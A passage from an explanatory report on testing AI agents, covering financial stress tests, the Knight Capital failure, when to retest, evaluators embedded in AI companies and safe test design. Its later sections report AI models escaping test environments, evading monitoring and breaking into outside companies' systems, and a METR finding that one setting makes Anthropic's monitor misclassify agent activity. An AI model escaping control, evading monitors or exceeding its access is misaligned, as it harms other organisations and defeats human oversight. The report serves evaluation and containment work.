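The trial can't show how much newer models would help, because participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with extra scaffolds and tools. In the invented table, a test with the old model and no tools would not have revealed the 40% either. But the trial also doesn't show that newer models would help much more, since better answers may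 not improve anyone's manual skill.

It also leaves out skilled users, who might get more from the same model because they can spot its mistakes. To measure how expertise and AI interact, researchers would need four groups: novices and experts, each with and without AI. That would take a lot of time. Participants in this trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Recording each step, as this trial did, at least lets researchers see partial progress when few people finish.

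### Testing about 50 firms at once

A trial of individuals can't show how organisations will react to one another. Financial regulators have the same problem, because they usually stress-test a single sector to see whether each firm could survive a given shock. The Bank of England (2024) ran a broader test, the "system-wide exploratory scenario", with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms.

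In the first round, the Bank described an imaginary ten-day crisis in which political tensions shook markets and a hedge fund collapsed. Each firm calculated its losses and explained what it would do. The Bank's staff combined the answers, estimated the effect on whole markets and looked for plans that conflicted. In the second round, the staff discussed these conflicts with the firms and made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions. They then asked each firm how its answers would change.

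The results, published in November 2024, included a conflict between firms' plans that no firm could have found alone. Many funds planned to raise cash by borrowing more from banks through repo, a type of short-term loan secured on assets such as government bonds. The banks had the cash, but they generally did not intend to lend more at the start of a crisis, and some might not even renew existing loans. Anyone testing a single fund or bank could have judged its plan sound. The funds' mistake was similar to that of the portfolio insurers of 1987, who assumed that somebody would buy their futures.

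The firms' plans also conflicted in the corporate bond market. Several sectors expected to sell these bonds quickly, while banks would buy only a limited amount and other buyers would arrive slowly. The Bank of England warned of a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices must fall fast before anyone will buy. By contrast, purchases and sales of British government bonds roughly balanced.

These were only plans, and people may act differently in a real crisis. The exercise also used the firms' financial positions from October 2023. At that time, hedge funds were lending more cash than they borrowed in the repo market for government bonds, but they became large borrowers during 2024, so one important input was out of date before the report came out.

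Two rounds may also be too few to show the full effect of feedback. The initial shock and two rounds of reactions add up to 88% of the eventual fall if each round is half the size of the one before, but only 27% if each is nine tenths the size.

A second exercise, the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), is under way. It describes a five-year global recession and its effect on private equity and private credit, meaning investments in companies and loans that mostly don't trade on public markets. After the first round, the 46 volunteer participants receive a summary of what the others did and can revise their answers. The Bank says on its launch page that it wants to find interactions that institutions "working alone cannot assess". It plans to share first-round results by the end of 2026 and run the second round early in 2027 (Milliken and Seers, 2026).

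Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for a later stress test, though the Bank has not decided. Officials worry that AI trading agents could respond to a shock in similar ways and make it worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and suppliers.

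AI agents should be easier to test than banks in one respect. A bank can only describe what its staff would do in a crisis, while a company can run a copy of its agent in a simulated market with copies of other companies' agents and see what happens. The companies would have to agree to lend the copies, and the simulation would need people who could override the agents, since real traders might switch them off.

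### How an untested change ruined Knight Capital

Software can go out of date faster than a bank's finances. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of changes that had each seemed harmless on its own. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the causes back nine years.

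Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

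In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the programme began on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order.

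The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and incoming orders began to turn on Power Peg there too. The old code had never run with the new orders, so the staff had created another untested combination, though they probably thought they were returning to a safe earlier version.

The loss required at least three things to coincide: the moved counter, the reused setting and the missed server. A simple second check of the servers could have prevented it, as could a test of Power Peg in 2005. Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but staff did not generally read messages of that kind.

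Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, one of its officials said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned.

That advice would have helped here, though it may sound like a return to checking parts one by one. Engineers could have recognized that a router might send too many orders without foreseeing the strange combination that made it do so. An automatic comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router could have stopped the trading within seconds, whatever the cause. A company can similarly limit how much money an AI agent may spend or how many emails it may send in an hour, even if nobody can predict why it might exceed the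 limit.

### When to test again

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) advises companies to reassess an AI agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or context of use. Knight's experience suggests also reassessing after a part is removed, since going back to an earlier version can create a new combination too.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
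|---|---|---|
| New model, including a supplier's update | It may succeed with tools that the old model used badly | The whole package |
| New tool | It may supply the one step that an attack lacked | The new tool together with the existing tools and permissions |
| New permission | The same mistake may do more harm | The worst action the agent can now take |
| New user group | They may trust the agent more, or try to misuse it | A trial with people from that group |
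| Removal or return to an earlier version | The old part may not suit the newer settings | The exact combination that will run |

Liu and colleagues also give a group of agents the risk rating of its riskiest member, so that a low average doesn't hide one dangerous agent. This method can still miss the risk from an interaction between two agents with moderate ratings, for instance if one reads confidential files and passes them to another that sends email. A company should therefore treat a new connection between agents like a new tool.

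Companies can't run every test after every small change, so a sensible compromise is to run a short set of tests after each change and the full set after a major one. But short tests miss gradual increases in risk. If an update raises the success rate of an attack from 5% to 6%, evaluators would need about 4,200 runs of each version before the difference was twice its standard error. Twenty updates of that size would raise the rate to 25%, and none of them would look alarming. Evaluators should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full test.

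Companies also need to test on a regular schedule, because some changes happen outside the package, where its owner may not notice them. The lending service bZx, for example, became unsafe when other people began to offer cheap temporary loans.

### Evaluators inside the company

No one is well placed to test everything, since customers usually can't inspect the model and developers don't see most customers' packages. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an online connection, so they have seen little of the models' inner workings or of customers' packages.

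*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-like access to staff, documents and internal systems. Regulators already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

Two early trials show why this might help. In March 2026 one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing one setting would make the system misclassify an agent's activity, and that activity would then be much less likely to be monitored. An outsider would have struggled to find this flaw without knowing how Anthropic's systems fitted together.

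That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Even on site, the investigators could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

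The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes. The assessments would start with how companies monitor their agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

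Companies may worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, or take up too much staff time. There are also few qualified evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies such as supervised access and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a competitor, and they think the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. They seem right about packages that exist only inside the company, since outsiders cannot otherwise test them. But they also mention the option of a clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication, which would defeat much of the purpose because the public would see mainly the favourable results.

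### When the test causes the harm

Evaluators can also create the danger they are testing for. During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Charnock and colleagues also cite three incidents during hacking tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet through badly configured environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A Meta model reportedly did something similar.

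*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why tests can be riskier than normal use. Evaluators may not yet know what a new model can do, and they sometimes turn off safeguards to see what it would do without them. They also give an agent a goal and let it keep trying. If its first approach fails, it may look for another, including one that leads out of the test.

Lu recommends surrounding the test environment with a second barrier that keeps working even when evaluators relax the controls inside. Evaluators can place imitation services between the two barriers to see what an agent does if it gets past the inner one. Someone should also check independently that each control works, for example by confirming from network records that it blocked a test connection.

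Evaluators also need to plan how to stop a test. An agent may have scheduled tasks or given work to other agents, and that work can continue after the agent stops. A program might even start when the agent's regular signal disappears, so shutting the agent down would trigger it. Knight's attempted repair similarly spread its problem to seven more servers. Lu therefore wants evaluators to record everything an agent starts and to cancel all of it together.

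The barriers make tests less realistic, since an agent may behave differently with an imitation email service than with a real one. Evaluators could begin with the weakest package and add parts gradually, but they should not use the early results to decide how strong the barriers must be. In the invented example, the three weaker packages succeeded at most 6% of the time and suggested a rate of 9% for the full package, but the full package succeeded 40% of the time, and the barriers would have had to hold against it.

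Tests without human participants can be fairly cheap to run. The median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra in the British hacking tests was $168. At that price, the 400 runs in the invented example would cost about $67,000. Building a safe and realistic environment may cost far more. Lu suggests that organisations share these environments and reuse evidence about their controls, so that each team needs to check only what is different in its own test. This would help smaller organisations and countries, but a flaw in a shared barrier could let agents escape from every team's tests.
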